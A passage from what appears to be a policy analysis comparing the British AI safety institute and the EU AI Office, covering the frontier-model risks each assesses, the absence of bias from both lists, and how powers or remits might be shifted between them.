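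The two bodies also look for nearly the same dangers in frontier models. The British institute works on cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, which are essentially the four risks that every signatory to the EU's code of practice must assess. Neither list includes bias. Fundamental rights therefore affect the Commission's frontier work less than its public statements suggest.

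The method argument is stronger than the framing argument for frontier AI, but weaker for everything else. Parliament could give the British institute the AI Office's main powers in a single act, and the institute's scientists could keep running the same tests. Asking them to investigate discrimination would take no legislation, but it would mean reversing an explicit decision about the institute's purpose and hiring people with different skills.
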